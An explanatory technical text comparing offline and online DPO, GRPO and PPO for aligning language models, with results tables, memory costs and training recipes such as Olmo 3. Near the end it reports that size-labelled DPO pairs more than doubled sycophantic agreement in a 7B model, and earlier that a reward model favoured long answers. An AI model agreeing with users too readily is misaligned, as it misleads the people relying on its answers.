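When a new method beats DPO, the improvement may come from its data rather than its loss, because new methods often train on more, better or more recent responses. With the data fixed, a new loss often makes only a small difference. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the pairwise loss proposed in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. In another experiment, researchers kept DPO's loss but generated new responses during training, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by almost 30 points.

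### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss needs a winner and a loser for each prompt, but it doesn't matter to the loss who wrote them. Online DPO takes both from the policy itself:

1. Copy the current policy into a generator.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt in a batch from the generator.
3. Score the responses with a reward model or a rule, and choose a winner and a loser for each prompt.
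4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy has had $s$ updates, then return to step 1.

Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline when $s$ is infinite, because the generator then never changes. Values in between are called semi-online. Iterative DPO is a semi-online method that updates the generator infrequently, usually working through the whole prompt set before generating new responses.

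Suppose that training for helpfulness has already made the refusal in the drain example (response 4) rare. Training on an offline dataset that contains the pair 1 over 4 would keep widening the gap between those two responses. An online method would mostly sample responses 1, 2 and 3, so the judge would compare responses that the policy still produces.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem that gives a more general reason to use new samples. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Offline methods such as DPO need the following condition to hold for every policy $\pi$ if they are to converge to the best one:

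$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big]\le C.$$

For a policy that always gives the same response $y$, the left side is $1/\mu(y\mid x)$. Every possible response would therefore need a probability of at least $1/C$ in the data, which is unrealistic for text. Online reinforcement learning needs the condition only for the optimal policy, but it also needs accurate scores for the new responses, so part of the problem moves to the reward model.

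*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how offline training can fail. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The only preference in the dataset is for the first response over the second. Nobody has judged the third response, but a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still has the lowest possible DPO loss. Other policies do too, so DPO will not necessarily produce this one. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23. Online training would sample such a response and have it scored.

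### The same model, prompts and rewards

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO and with DPO at several values of $s$. One task was solving mathematics problems from the NuminaMath dataset, where a rule checked the answers. The other was answering 1,000 real user requests from WildChat, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the responses.

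For the user requests, DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For mathematics, it trained on a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and skipped prompts that did not have both. The GRPO runs used the Dr. GRPO formula but kept a KL penalty.

The first two columns of the table give accuracy after training on mathematics, and the last two give scores after training on user requests. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

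| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO in this experiment trained on responses the model itself had generated before training. In the user-request task, the reference policy also stayed fixed in every DPO run. The 30-point gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 therefore comes from how outdated the offline responses were.

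The training responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, semi-online DPO scored 58.9 on MATH-500 with $s=100$, where the generator was updated about every 6,400 prompts. For user requests, training was too unstable at $s=100$, so the researchers used values of 5 and 10.

Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that online DPO does slightly better than GRPO, but the result depends on the benchmark. Online DPO leads by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO leads by 4 points on Arena-Hard, where the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. On NuminaMath, the 0.8-point difference is about one standard error. These margins of error cover only the evaluation, so another training run could give a different order. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and answers became longer during online training. Some of the gain may come from this bias,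 despite AlpacaEval 2's length correction.

The close results in mathematics are less surprising than they look. Online DPO updated the reference policy together with the generator, so at $s=1$ the policy and the reference policy should be identical at every update. Every update is then like DPO's first, when all pairs have a weight of 1/2. With $g_+$ and $g_-$ again for the average gradients for correct and wrong answers, and $p$ for the share of correct ones, the average updates for a prompt with both kinds of answer are

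$$\text{online DPO: }\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_+-g_-),\qquad\text{GRPO without its penalty: }\;\propto\;p(1-p)\,(g_+-g_-).$$

Both methods push the policy in the same direction on each prompt. They differ in how much weight they give to easy and hard prompts, and in how noisy the updates are. Because the reference policy changes so often, nothing ties the policy to the original model. But with a fixed reference policy, answers in the mathematics task sometimes became extremely short and performance fell.

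Two further experiments changed only the loss. One applied DPO to every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, and the other combined this loss with GRPO's. Neither made a substantial difference, so the choice between these losses seems to matter little with new responses and rewards of only 0 or 1. Graded preference scores could give a different result, because they make some pairs more informative than others.

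### Two kinds of reward in one model

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train models on both tasks. Each prompt had only one reward, so the two rewards never conflicted on the same response, though they could still interfere through the model's shared parameters.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
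| User requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks here, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores differ from those in the previous table. Training on user requests alone made the model much worse at mathematics, and training on them last erased the earlier mathematics gains. Training on mathematics last preserved most of the model's ability in both chat and mathematics. The two-stage models had more training in total, so their higher chat scores don't prove that separate stages are better than mixing the tasks.

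### Earlier comparisons with PPO

In 2024, researchers mostly asked whether DPO could replace PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs they used for DPO. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks ($p<0.05$). It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 points higher on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

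The data had a larger effect. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Dataset size explains little of this range, because HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as Anthropic's dialogues, with about 159,000.

How developers combined criteria also mattered. Choosing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback by the average of their ratings on each criterion gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using a single overall rating. This 0.7-point difference is the same size as PPO's average lead over DPO.

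Xu and colleagues found larger differences between the methods. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined these labels into one preference by choosing the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The second to fourth rows of the table add one change at a time to DPO. A separate evaluation model measured helpfulness.

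| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| First fine-tune on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also drop pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also drop pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The share of safe responses rose from 55 to 96 percent without any change to the loss. The last filter reduced helpfulness, probably because only pairs with two safe responses had helpfulness labels in the combined data. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

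On Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42 percent of comparisons with DPO and lost 30 percent. Against iterative DPO, it won 36 percent and lost 28 percent. The rest were ties. PRO, the listwise method based on repeated choice, was also tested and had a reward of 0.529, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the model before preference training.

PPO's advantage was largest on programming competitions. On CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 percent of problems before training with either method, 22.4 percent after PPO, 3.2 percent after iterative DPO, and none after DPO without new samples. But the researchers had tuned PPO carefully. On introductory problems from another benchmark, APPS, their first version of PPO scored 18.0 percent, iterative DPO 34.2 percent, and the tuned PPO 44.4 percent. These results have no error bars, and comparing a tuned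 method with a less tuned one provides little evidence about the losses themselves.

### Memory, sampling and labels

The table compares the methods' costs when a reward model scores the responses. With verifiable rewards, a rule takes its place.

| Method | Models it trains | Frozen models | New responses per prompt | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | policy | reference | none | one comparison per pair, before training |
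| Online DPO | policy | reference, reward model | two or more | a score for each new response |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward model | usually eight or more | a score for each new response |
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | often one | a score for each new response |

With common settings, a model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the optimiser stores several numbers for each one, while a frozen model needs 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, offline DPO needs about 144 gigabytes, online DPO and GRPO 160, and PPO 288. A separate generator adds 16 gigabytes to each online method. Processing the text takes further memory, and online DPO needs less of it than GRPO because its update processes only two responses per prompt, however many it sampled.

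Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and eight more to generate and score text. A semi-online method makes it easier to keep all 40 in use, because the generator can produce responses for later steps while the policy trains. Sampling more responses per prompt did not always justify the extra computation. GRPO scored 55.7 on MATH-500 with four responses per prompt, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

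Online training doesn't necessarily need more human labels. Ivison and colleagues trained models with PPO and DPO on the same labelled pairs. Developers can also use a reward model to train on unlabelled prompts. When PPO used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and practice questions from GSM8K, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46 to 62 percent. Such prompts helped less with weaker reward models, so this works only if the reward model can score the new material accurately.

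### Recipes that use both

Developers can also use offline DPO first and online reinforcement learning afterwards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recipe in detail. The Allen Institute for AI developed the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and released the data and code for every stage.

Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through three training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning. The second is DPO on pairs of responses with a clear difference in quality, which the developers used because they found that it improved reasoning beyond what imitation could achieve. The third is OlmoRL, a version of GRPO with later improvements, applied to mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat.

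In an ablation, reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. This result supports keeping the DPO stage, but the ablation did not compare offline DPO with online DPO at that stage.

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, is trained in the same three stages for partly different reasons. Its DPO data includes multi-turn conversations and favours concise answers. Reinforcement learning then improves its core skills while its answers stay short. All three post-training stages for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, including repeated runs to find good settings, took about nine of the 56 days from the start of training to evaluation.

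According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the DPO pairs in Olmo 3 were made without a judge, using a response from Qwen3 32B as the winner and one from Qwen3 0.6B as the loser. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Pairing responses by model size is much cheaper than human labelling, but the policy can learn any habit that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one.

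One such habit may be agreeing with users too readily. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training only on the pairs labelled by model size produced a higher rate than training only on the judged pairs. Both runs used the same loss, so the difference must come from the data.

Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, also went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This order fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that training on mathematics last preserved more than training on user requests last. But they used online DPO for both stages, so their experiment tested the order of the rewards, not the algorithms.

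Smaller teams may choose differently. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which develops a language model for statistics, first tried GRPO, found it unstable and complex, and switched to DPO. It did not run the two methods from all the same starting models, so this shows how much work GRPO can take to set up, not which method gives better results.

### Comparisons that are missing

No published study seems to compare λ-DPO with LiPO-λ or GRPO on the same data. Sun and colleagues compared λ-DPO only with pairwise losses, and the tests of LiPO-λ did not include methods that keep criteria separate. It is therefore unknown whether mixing the targets for several criteria works better than adding up the scores and training with an ordinary ranking loss or GRPO.

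A fair test would give all three methods the same prompts, the same starting model and separate scores on conflicting criteria. It would also run each method with both fixed and newly sampled responses. The LiPO-λ and λ-DPO losses don't require an offline dataset, since a developer could sample and score a new list of responses at every step. Longer lists helped offline DPO considerably, but they might help less online, where the policy can produce new pairs for the same prompt at any time.

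*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares iterative DPO with offline methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and evaluates every result with the same "gold" reward model, based on Mistral 7B. One of the offline methods first trains a separate preference model, then fits the policy's implicit rewards to that model's scores with a squared-error loss. Researchers could extend the comparison by using one gold model per criterion to measure whether a multi-criteria method reaches the trade-off set by its weights.

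The controlled studies also don't account for disagreement between people. Each uses a single reward model, rule or pooled set of labels, so none can show whether online training serves different groups of annotators better or worse than offline training. A policy that keeps sampling and improving against one pooled reward could move further towards the majority's preferences than one trained on a fixed dataset, but testing this would require a separate reward for each group.
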